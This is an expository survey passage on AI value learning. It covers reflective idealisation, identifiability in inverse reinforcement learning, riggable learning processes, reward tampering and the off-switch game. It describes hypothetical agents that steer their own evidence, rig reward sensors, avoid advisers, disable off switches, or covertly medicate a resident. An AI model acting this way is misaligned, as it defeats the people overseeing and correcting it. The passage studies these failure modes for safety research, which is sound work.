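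To say which result counts, we need to say which way of reflecting is right. We could require that everyone be fully informed. This would correct Lonnie's mistake about the milk, but the altruist would still have to decide how to weigh her intuitions against simple principles, and which of two conflicting desires to give up.

Alternatively, each person could reflect in whatever way she now thinks best. But she may have conflicting views about that too, and the proposal leaves no room to criticize her present views on reflection. In practice, if a method of reasoning implied that she should give up something she cherished, she might well reject the method instead.

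The remaining option is to use the method she would choose after reflecting properly, which is circular. Carlsmith points out that requiring only that people endorse a method after using it is too easy to satisfy. Anyone able to brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

The problem grows as reflection takes a person further from who she is now. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light in patterns, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. It thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that the question must have an answer.

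Carlsmith grants that all reasonable methods of reflection might lead to the same place. His argument doesn't rule this out, and settling the question would take knowledge of human psychology that nobody has. But the argument does show that such convergence is a substantial assumption, which a theorist can't justify just by adding the words "on reflection". Carlsmith thinks that people partly create their values by choosing. If he is right, there may be no fact about a person's values for an agent to discover until she has made certain choices.

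Dependence on order also lets a value learner cheat by influencing which values a person comes to endorse. An agent that talks to the altruist every day can choose whether to recommend the novel before or after her friend falls ill, much as the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. If egoists are easier to satisfy, the agent may have a reason to recommend the novel early, even if it predicts perfectly what she will endorse on every path.

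### Whether a utility function can represent the result

Even a person with settled values may not have a utility function. Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. No assignment of numbers fits these preferences, because New York's number would have to be higher than itself. She also loses money by paying to trade her holiday tickets around the loop. In Carlsmith's example, she decides on reflection to rank New York first and Los Angeles last. But she could equally well break the loop by reversing either of her other two preferences, and knowing that the loop costs her money doesn't help her choose which one to reverse.

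Preferences can also have gaps. After years of thought, someone may still be unable to rank a life as a doctor against a life as a musician, and a slightly higher salary in one career may not change that. If she were indifferent, the higher salary would make her prefer that career. A single utility function has to rank one career above the other or assign them equal value. A set of utility functions can represent the gap if one option counts as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher.

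Yudkowsky acknowledges in passing that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so using one to represent a person's preferences introduces some mismatch. How much this matters depends on the theorem. A result that only requires comparing two actions may still hold if the person's preferences have gaps elsewhere, but an agent that maximises expected utility over all outcomes needs a utility for each of them.

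### Values for things nobody has considered

A utility function over all outcomes has to cover ones the person has never thought about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls this the value generalisation problem. People reveal their attitudes to only a small part of what they care about, and two utility functions can match on that part but differ on new technologies or unprecedented disasters. The problem gets worse as an agent becomes able to bring about more kinds of outcome.

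The paper's answer is to infer values from other values. Most of us have never found a scorpion in our bedroom, but anyone who knows that we value our health can tell that we wouldn't want one there. If an outcome *o* affects other outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the paper gives its value as

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value of *o* for its own sake, and the impact on each $x_i$ is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value from $x_i$. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated then has an impact of −4 − (−10) = 6, which is its whole value if she doesn't care about it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her. An ordinary utility function includes the 6 but not the reason for it,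 so an agent that learned only the number could not work out what she would think of a new flu drug.

This is a promising way to extend values to new cases, and it helps with Lonnie too, since an agent could replace his beliefs about milk with accurate ones and recalculate. It works less well for $r(o)$. For example, if a pill could abolish grief, an agent may be able to infer from Miriam's other values that she would welcome the extra sleep and the working days saved, but not whether she would think it bad in itself to feel nothing when her mother dies. Miriam may not know that herself until she has thought about it for a long time.

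### Whether many people's results combine

The assistance game has one human, so its theorems don't cover how to combine different people's values. Anyone who applies the theorems to humanity has to decide how to combine them.

Utility functions are difficult to combine because their numbers have no natural unit. Suppose Ann wants the town to build a park and Ben wants a library. If each gives their favourite 1 and the alternative 0, the totals are equal. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten changes neither her preferences nor the gambles she would accept, but now the park wins by 10 to 1. Somebody has to decide how Ann's units compare with Ben's. As crazy88 and their co-author note, the same difficulty arises within one life, when a person's idealised selves at different ages disagree.

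Yudkowsky would give more weight to wishes that people hold strongly and without contradiction, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. This requires a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. He considered letting each person's volition count separately instead, but the programmers would then have to decide permanently how individuals affect one another and who counts as an individual. He worries particularly that infants' minds, if extrapolated on their own, might not want to become what adults would recognise as human.

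### What becomes of the guarantee

Dewey's agent weighs its candidate utility functions by how likely each is to be the right one. If no utility function is the right one, the agent can still calculate with these probabilities and act on them, but they can't be accurate, just as a forecast that gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning can't be accurate if the election is never held. The condition "correctly recognises the reflectively endorsed utility" is undefined in that case, so a theorem with that premise doesn't apply to any agent.

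crazy88 and the co-author defend extrapolated volition partly on the ground that it only has to help an AI *estimate* what people value, so it can tolerate errors that would ruin a definition of value. For building a useful machine, that is a fair point. It doesn't rescue a theorem that compares the agent's estimate with the truth, because the theorem still needs a truth.

A better reply is that a guarantee may not need a unique target. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, however much they disagree about other things, so it would still be a mistake for him to do so. A theorist could replace the single target with a set 𝒯 that contains the result of every acceptable way of reflecting. She could then offer either of two guarantees.

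She might promise that the agent serves *some* member of 𝒯. Yudkowsky takes roughly this view. He accepts that there may be several self-consistent endpoints and is content with any that makes a nice place to live. The existing theorems still apply, since she can pick one member and treat it as the true one. But if the altruist could have become either an altruist or an egoist on reflection, and the agent serves the egoist, the theorems guarantee nothing for the altruist.

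The other promise is that the agent does nothing that *any* member of 𝒯 ranks below stopping. In the protest example, the agent was ready to act before anyone protested because the plan looked good on average, although one of its two candidate utility functions ranked the plan far below doing nothing. If both functions are acceptable endpoints for the same people, no further evidence will show that one of them is wrong. The stricter promise requires the agent to stop in that case, but allows a plan worth +3 under one function and +2 under the other. It also avoids the problem of Ann's units, because the agent compares each plan with stopping under each function separately, and multiplying a function by ten doesn't change whether it ranks the plan above stopping.

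This requirement makes it harder to act. The more ways of reflecting the theorist accepts, the fewer plans pass under all of them, and doing nothing is sometimes harmful too. As a compromise, Yudkowsky's early rules for extrapolated volition require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, he thinks that if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with it but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have.

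The stricter promise needs new proofs, since a theorem about an agent that learns one true θ doesn't cover an agent that has to satisfy every θ in a set. Someone still has to decide which ways of reflecting are acceptable, which raises Carlsmith's difficulties again. But they matter less here, because a vague boundary affects only plans on which the members whose inclusion is in doubt disagree with the rest. For example, a plan to turn all farmland over to brickmaking would fail under any sensible boundary.

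## What it takes to read human behaviour as evidence of values

Even if Miriam has settled values that a utility function can represent, a value learner still has to infer them from what she does and says. The theorems usually assume that it does this correctly. That requires her utility function to be among the agent's candidates, with enough prior weight for evidence to identify it. The likelihoods have to describe how people with given values behave, including their mistakes. The agent also must not be able to steer the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy.

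### Candidates and priors

Realisability, the premise that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose the man with the kettle assumes his colleague is either a tea drinker, who picks tea nine times in ten, or a coffee drinker, who picks coffee nine times in ten. In fact she likes both about equally, and over 100 days she picks tea 55 times and coffee 45 times. Each tea multiplies the odds that she is a tea drinker by nine, and each coffee divides them by nine. If he started at even odds, he now puts them at $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to one that she is a tea drinker, so he stops asking and brings her tea every day.

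He might notice that a tea drinker should have picked tea about 90 times. But Bayesian updating only compares his two hypotheses with each other, and "tea drinker" fits the choices better than the alternative, even though neither fits them well.

The prior can cause similar trouble even when the true hypothesis is among those considered. Suppose a care-home robot gives a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that a resident doesn't want his life prolonged. It treats each refusal of medicine as separate evidence, nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The robot then needs ten refusals to conclude that he probably doesn't want his life prolonged. By then it may have hidden the tablets in his food nine times. If the prior had been exactly zero, no number of refusals would have been enough.

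### Allowing for mistakes

In inverse reinforcement learning, the likelihood comes from what researchers call a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three models that most programs use. The simplest says that people always act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, says that people usually choose better actions over worse ones:

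$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one with probability 0.73 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. The remaining model, causal entropy maximisation, adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Skalse and Abate suggest it may fit someone who takes a slow direct train because she might miss a connection on the faster route.

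These models allow for random slips, but many mistakes are systematic. Suppose Nadia would, on reflection, rather save her money for a flat, but she buys coffee at the station on 95 mornings in 100 because she is tired and the stall is next to the platform. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$ will infer that the coffee is worth about 2.9 units more to her than the money. Another year of the same choices would only make the program more confident in this estimate.

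A program with a good model of how people decide can still misjudge their values if it lacks information they had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this problem in healthcare, where records may omit things the decision-maker could see. For example, a doctor might withhold a standard drug because her patient has just described a bad reaction to it. If nobody wrote this down, the program may infer that she cares little about the patient's recovery. Benac and colleagues' method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

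### One policy and many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the published version of their 2017 impossibility paper, shows that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's values and the correct model of their behaviour. A program that tries to learn the two together from behaviour alone may therefore still end up with a wrong model.

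The observer knows the person's whole policy, $\pi$, and has to split it into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. The observer considers every possible reward function, so realisability holds, but this doesn't help, because every reward function fits the policy when paired with some planner.

Here are some of the pairs that fit Nadia's behaviour equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | How an agent that believed this would help Nadia |
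|---|---|---|
| Gives in to nearby temptations | Savings matter more than coffee | Help her resist the stall |
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Bring her coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing what she does |
| Ignores the reward function | 0 for everything | Do nothing in particular |

For perfectly rational people, Amin and Singh had shown in 2016 that watching them in enough different environments removes the ambiguity that matters. It doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce Nadia's behaviour in every environment she visits. Mindermann and Armstrong also express the problem in terms of likelihoods. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

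$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and this is undefined until someone says how probable each planner is.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Scientists often choose the simplest of many theories that fit the data. One could do the same here by giving each pair of planner and reward function a prior probability that falls with its complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They show that the strange pairs are always close to the simplest.

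The argument takes two steps. Any pair that fits Nadia's behaviour contains a description of that behaviour, since one can recover her policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to print the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build a strange pair with a few more lines of code. "Ignore the reward and follow this policy" is one, and "give 1 for following this policy, and take the action with the highest reward" is another. If $K$ is complexity and $c$ is a constant that covers these short additions, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour,

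$$K(\text{strange pair})\le K(p,R)+c$$

The explanation in which Nadia wants to save but gives in to temptation is longer, because it must specify how strong the temptation is, when it applies, and which of her other habits are mistakes. Suppose this takes 100 extra bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so the sensible explanation starts out about $10^{30}$ times less probable than a strange one. No observation can narrow the gap, because both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

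A preference for simpler explanations doesn't even distinguish a reward function from its negative. Given any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour, one can flip the sign of the reward function and use a planner that flips it back before acting. The new pair also fits, and is more complex by only two minus signs. An agent that gave a reward function and its negative equal weight would value every action at zero.

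Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the strange pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. They conjecture, with supporting evidence but no proof, that the sensible pair is more complex. One of their examples is the anchoring bias, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include the size of such effects for every product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked about a well-known puzzle over choices between gambles, people differed on which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. If sensible people split the same behaviour into values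 and mistakes differently, the right split must contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. A perverse language could encode the sensible pair as a single 0 and give everything else an extremely long encoding. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language in which operations like flipping a sign are short, which seems fair. A designer who chose a language that favoured the sensible pair would be building her opinion about human values into that choice.

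### Normative assumptions

Neither behaviour nor simplicity identifies the right pair, so the designer has to add normative assumptions. For instance, she might have the program assume that when people say they regret a choice, the choice was probably a mistake. Without that assumption, Nadia's statement that she regrets the coffee is only more behaviour, which could also be explained by a planner that makes her say such things regardless of what she wants.

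Most of Nadia's friends could tell that she would rather have saved the money. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that their theorem applies to people as well, so her friends must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. If people do share such assumptions, the result is less discouraging than it first appears, because designers could try to write down a small set of them and let the program learn the rest. The assumptions won't be neutral, though, since people from different cultures may explain the same behaviour differently.

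Another suggestion is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited thinking time in environments like those of our ancestors. The planner would then follow from a theory of efficient computation. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are not.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data in a separate step from learning the reward function. Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties. Because inferring the planner from behaviour requires knowing something about the reward function, and vice versa, the approach also needs a starting point. This could be a set of tasks where the designers already know what people want, or an assumption that people are nearly rational, either of which would be a normative assumption.

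### How accurate the behavioural model has to be

No designer will write a perfect model of human behaviour. Value learning would still be practical if a nearly correct model led to nearly correct values, and Skalse and Abate set out to find when it does. They measure errors with distances between reward functions that reflect how badly someone could do by optimising the wrong one. Comparing the rewards directly would be misleading, because if one function gives 0.01 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and another does the reverse, they are numerically close but optimising them leads to opposite actions.

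Skalse and Abate show that if a standard behavioural model is correct, several reward functions will still fit, but the ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent uses what it learned in the same environment. Suppose a commuter always takes the number 8 bus, either because she likes it or because it is the quickest way to work. While the route is running, an agent can help her by putting her on the number 8 without knowing which reason is right. If the council scraps the route, the reason matters, because she might prefer a slower bus of the same kind in the first case and would want the next-quickest way to work in the second. Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models guarantees a safe transfer to new environments. This is a serious limitation for a value learner meant to do things people have never done before.

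Their results on misspecified models show that the standard models tolerate some errors but are very sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor, which measures how much less people care about a reward for each year they have to wait, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Suppose Leo, at 25, spends some money on a holiday instead of putting it into a pension for when he is 75. If he discounts by 1% a year, a reward 50 years away counts for about 0.61 of its value, so his choice implies that the pension would be worth at most about 1.7 holidays to him. If he discounts by 5% a year, it counts for only about 0.08, and the pension could be worth as much as 13 holidays. A program that assumes 1% when the true rate is 5% could seriously underestimate how much he will care about being poor when he is old. People also don't seem to discount at a constant rate,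 so any constant the program uses will be wrong.

Skalse and Abate find the same sensitivity to errors about what each action leads to. For example, someone may walk to work the long way because she thinks the bridge is closed. If the program assumes she knows it is open, it will infer that she enjoys the longer walk. Freedman and colleagues find that mistakes about which options people have can also be catastrophic.

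Other errors are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a program that is wrong about how random a woman's behaviour is. For one standard model of noisy choice, this only multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant. If the program assumes $\beta=1$ and the true value is 3, it infers that every difference between her options matters to her three times as much as it does, but it still ranks them correctly. The scale would matter if the program then weighed her wishes against someone else's, as with Ann's park and Ben's library.

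*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behaviour determines the reward function exactly if the researcher knows some way of acting that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. A researcher who assumed that standing still always has zero reward, for instance, would be wrong when a toddler is walking towards a pond. No amount of watching people would reveal where zero is, so exact identification also depends on a normative assumption.

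Even then, the method finds the right answer only if people make decisions as the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when they don't, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one behind their behaviour. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For instance, the program in the bridge example would infer a preference for long walks.

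Most methods also assume that people's behaviour stays the same while the program watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work made this assumption even for imperfect decision-makers, and studies people who are still finding out what they like. Someone who has just moved to a town may try every café once, which doesn't mean that she likes them all equally. People may also behave differently because a program is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that can recognise when someone is testing them, but it also applies to a man who orders salad only when his health app is running.

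### Steering the evidence

A program that watches people can misread them, and if it also acts, it can change what it will observe. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that values each cake it bakes at 1 and one that values each death it causes at 1. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first which they want, and it has worked out that they would say "cake".

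If the agent asks, it will become certain that cake is right, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5, and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it kills three people without asking. The agent has applied Dewey's formula correctly, but its evidence model is wrong because it allows the agent to know what the answer will be without changing its mind about what is right.

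Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

where $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. This puts the requirement from the fridge example in symbols: the agent's choice of action must not shift its beliefs about values on average, though what it then observes may. If the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right.

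This condition has a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but won't find out which is easier until just before it acts. It expects a reliable adviser to tell it that the right option is the hard one. If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1. If it avoids the adviser, it will make three of the easy thing and score 1.5 on average. Either way, the probability that cake is right averages 0.5, so the condition holds, and yet the agent avoids the adviser. To close the loophole, Armstrong requires the equation to hold given any further fact $h$:

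$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

Under this stronger condition, the agent has to already believe that cake is wrong if cakes are easy to make, so it gains nothing by avoiding the adviser. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the condition, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

Armstrong also describes an agent that avoids the problem in another way. When the programmers replace its utility function, it receives a constant amount of utility that exactly makes up for the change, so it has no reason to resist or cause the change. However, it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It also doesn't treat the programmers' instruction as evidence of anything, so whether it ends up with good values depends entirely on what they tell it. Armstrong calls getting the agent to converge on human-friendly values the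 "much bigger" part of the challenge.

### Learning processes that the agent cannot influence

In the 2020 paper about the child choosing a career, Armstrong and colleagues show how far an agent may go to steer what it learns. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because her answer makes banking the goal and yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and yields 1. But asking her is the worse choice under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, since it costs a point under each.

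They also trained simple agents in a simulated grid with a parent on each side, money at the top and a stethoscope at the bottom. When both parents would say "doctor" if asked, the agent learned never to ask. It went straight to the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it scored −0.1 by the doctor reward function.

An unriggable process still allows manipulation, and not only when the parents may disagree. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. Its goal is for its own colour to win, but before the toss it can press a switch that changes its goal to losing. The chance that the agent will want white to win is one half whether or not it presses the switch. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses it. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that processes like this are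 unstable and generally break down if the agent gets extra information. For instance, an agent that knew how the coin would land could use the switch to choose which colour it wants to win.

Armstrong's ideal is therefore an uninfluenceable process. *Uninfluenceable agents* gives an earlier version of the definition, in which all uncertainty about the right reward function has to come from uncertainty about the state of the world before the agent acted. One way to build such a process is to use a counterfactual. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put it in. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to maximise the reward function that *would* have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it won't learn anything about what would have been there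 by doing so.

But an uninfluenceable process may still learn the wrong thing. *Reward function learning the learning process*, also by Armstrong, describes a household robot that must find out whether to cook or wash. Its learning process is uninfluenceable if it asks an adult, but also if it asks a baby who answers at random, does the opposite of what the adult says, or never learns anything. Uninfluenceability removes one motive for corrupting the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent interprets the evidence correctly.

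Making the learning process uninfluenceable may also conflict with letting people correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process have to get a great deal right in advance. Armstrong is therefore willing to accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits.

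### Reward as evidence of utility

Everitt and Hutter apply a condition like Armstrong's to an agent that learns from rewards. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats a reward as evidence about the right utility function instead of maximising the reward itself. An evaluator looks at the state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility, but an agent that has tampered with its sensor will see a different number.

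The agent has two sets of beliefs, $B$ and $C$. $B$ is its forecast of the world, including $B(r\mid s)$, the probability that its sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$. $C$ is about utility functions, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the right utility function gives state $s$ the score $r$. The two should match when the sensor is working. If the agent has rigged its sensor so that it always shows 1, $B$ gives that reading a probability of 1, while $C$ still reflects uncertainty about how good the state is.

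In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, which values losing at −1, and 1/3 to another that values it at +1. Without any restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show 1. Only the second utility function values losing at 1, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal and scores 1. It has learned from rewards as a value learner should, but it is no safer than an agent that simply maximises reward.

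Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. It may take an action only if, for every state $s$ that it thinks the action might lead to, and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

This is the exact assumption under which the agent has no incentive to deceive itself. When it holds, the rewards the agent expects to see can't shift its beliefs about utility functions on average, and the value of an action reduces to

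$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing what its sensor shows. In the chess example, losing with a rigged sensor fails the test because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. Losing without rigging the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

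The condition requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree with each other, but they need not be true. An agent that was nearly certain that the aim of chess is to lose, and expected the evaluator to reward it for losing, would meet the condition. It would have no incentive to tamper with its sensor and would try to lose every game.

The theorem applies only under further assumptions. The agent must have at least one permitted action, and its two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor is working, or the test would rule out honest actions too. For the agent to learn the true utility function, its sensor must also stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent might still interfere by accident, and that someone else might tamper with the sensor.

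The designers have to make the beliefs agree. Everitt and Hutter propose finding states in which the sensor is certainly working and deriving $C$ from what the agent expects to see there. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two such states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose the sensor setting that showed the highest reward, while the restricted agent kept to permitted actions, which in most versions of the simulation meant leaving the sensor alone. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work.

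Everitt and Hutter also avoid human error by assuming that the evaluator never makes a mistake. If the right utility function assigns a state 0.3, she sends a reward of exactly 0.3. They suggest that the same method could work with human actions in place of rewards. The likelihood would then be the probability that someone with a given utility function takes a given action, so the designers would again need a behavioural model.

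### What each result assumes

The papers differ in how much they say about their own evidence models:

| Work | What it states | What it builds into the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and Armstrong | The observer knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly, and knows nothing about her planner | One fixed reward function lies behind everything she does |
| Skalse and Abate | A behavioural model links a person's reward function to her behaviour, and the model may be wrong | Her preferences take the form of a reward function, and her behaviour doesn't change as she learns |
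| Armstrong, on the agent with probabilities over utility functions | The agent can't expect its own actions to change its beliefs about values, whatever else it knows | Designers can supply the probability that each utility function is correct in each possible world |
| Armstrong and colleagues, on uninfluenceable learning | The environment alone determines the right reward function, and the agent knows the relevant probabilities | Someone has chosen a process that leads to the right values, and has defined terms like "asking" and "parent" |
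| Everitt and Hutter | The true utility function is among the candidates, the agent's two sets of beliefs agree when its sensor is working, and the sensor fails only if the agent interferes | The evaluator's reward is always exactly the true utility |

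## The off-switch theorem, assumption by assumption

The proof of the off-switch theorem takes only a few lines. Other researchers have since dropped most of its premises one at a time, so we can see how much of the conclusion depends on each.

### The game and the theorem

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that has a plan and a human who can press the robot's off switch. The robot wants to do what is best for her but is unsure what the plan is worth to her. It moves first and has three options:

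- It can act without her approval, for example by disabling the switch. She then gets the plan's utility, $U_a$, which may be negative.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her a utility of 0.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a utility of $U_a$, or switches it off, for a utility of 0.

She knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

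$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead if it is worth $U_a$. The robot calculates both expectations from its own beliefs and waits if Δ is positive.

Waiting can be better than both acting and stopping only if the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If she let every plan go ahead with the same probability *p*, waiting would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, which is never more than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which might also disable the robot but would provide no information about its plan.

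Their Theorem 1 assumes that she is rational, so she lets the plan go ahead if $U_a$ is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting then yields $U_a$ when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Whatever $U_a$ is, waiting yields at least as much as either acting or stopping. The same is true on average, so Δ is never negative.

We can also work out how large it is. Suppose the plan looks good on average, so that acting is the better alternative. Waiting and acting give different results only if the plan is in fact bad, and in that case waiting saves her the loss:

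$$\Delta=\Pr(U_a<0)\;\mathbb{E}[-U_a\mid U_a<0]$$

If the plan looks bad on average, the better alternative to waiting is stopping, and waiting gains $\Pr(U_a>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid U_a>0]$ over stopping. A robot that gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad therefore strictly prefers to wait.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. An AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking straight away has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve a booking worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 is the expected loss that Alice avoids by refusing, since there is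 a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, by 20 on average.

Neth adds a case in which Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but gains only 0.5. The incentive stays positive while Rob has any doubt, but it can become so small that a slight departure from the premises reverses it.

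### What the proof relies on

The paper states some of the following premises and builds others into the game:

- The robot's only goal is the human's utility.
- The human is rational, in the sense that she approves good plans and stops bad ones.
- She knows everything about the plan that the robot knows.
- The robot hears her answer correctly.
- The robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.
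- Asking costs nothing.
- Her decision is the only further information the robot can get before it acts.

Errors in the reward model can break the first of these assumptions, as the wrong sign did for Carey's robot. The easiest assumption to relax is that asking the human loses no utility. If answering a question at work lowers Alice's utility by more than 0.5, Rob does better in the second hotel case by booking without asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption.

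### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves relax the premise that the human is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler would press the switch for reasons that have little to do with the car's driving.

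To study cases between the toddler and a perfectly rational adult, they use Boltzmann rationality, the model of noisy choice from the previous section. With only two options, it becomes

$$\pi(U_a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U_a/\tau}}$$

Here τ is 1/β, so a larger τ means noisier choices. If τ is 1, she lets through a plan worth −0.5 about 38% of the time but a plan worth −5 less than 1% of the time.

They also assume that the robot's beliefs about $U_a$ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then says

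$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to approve a slightly better plan, and *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The proof uses a standard fact about normal distributions, that $\mathbb{E}[U_a\,\pi(U_a)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]$. The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]$ minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch.

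The term with the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if interruptions happened at random. The other term is what the robot gains because her interruptions carry information, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

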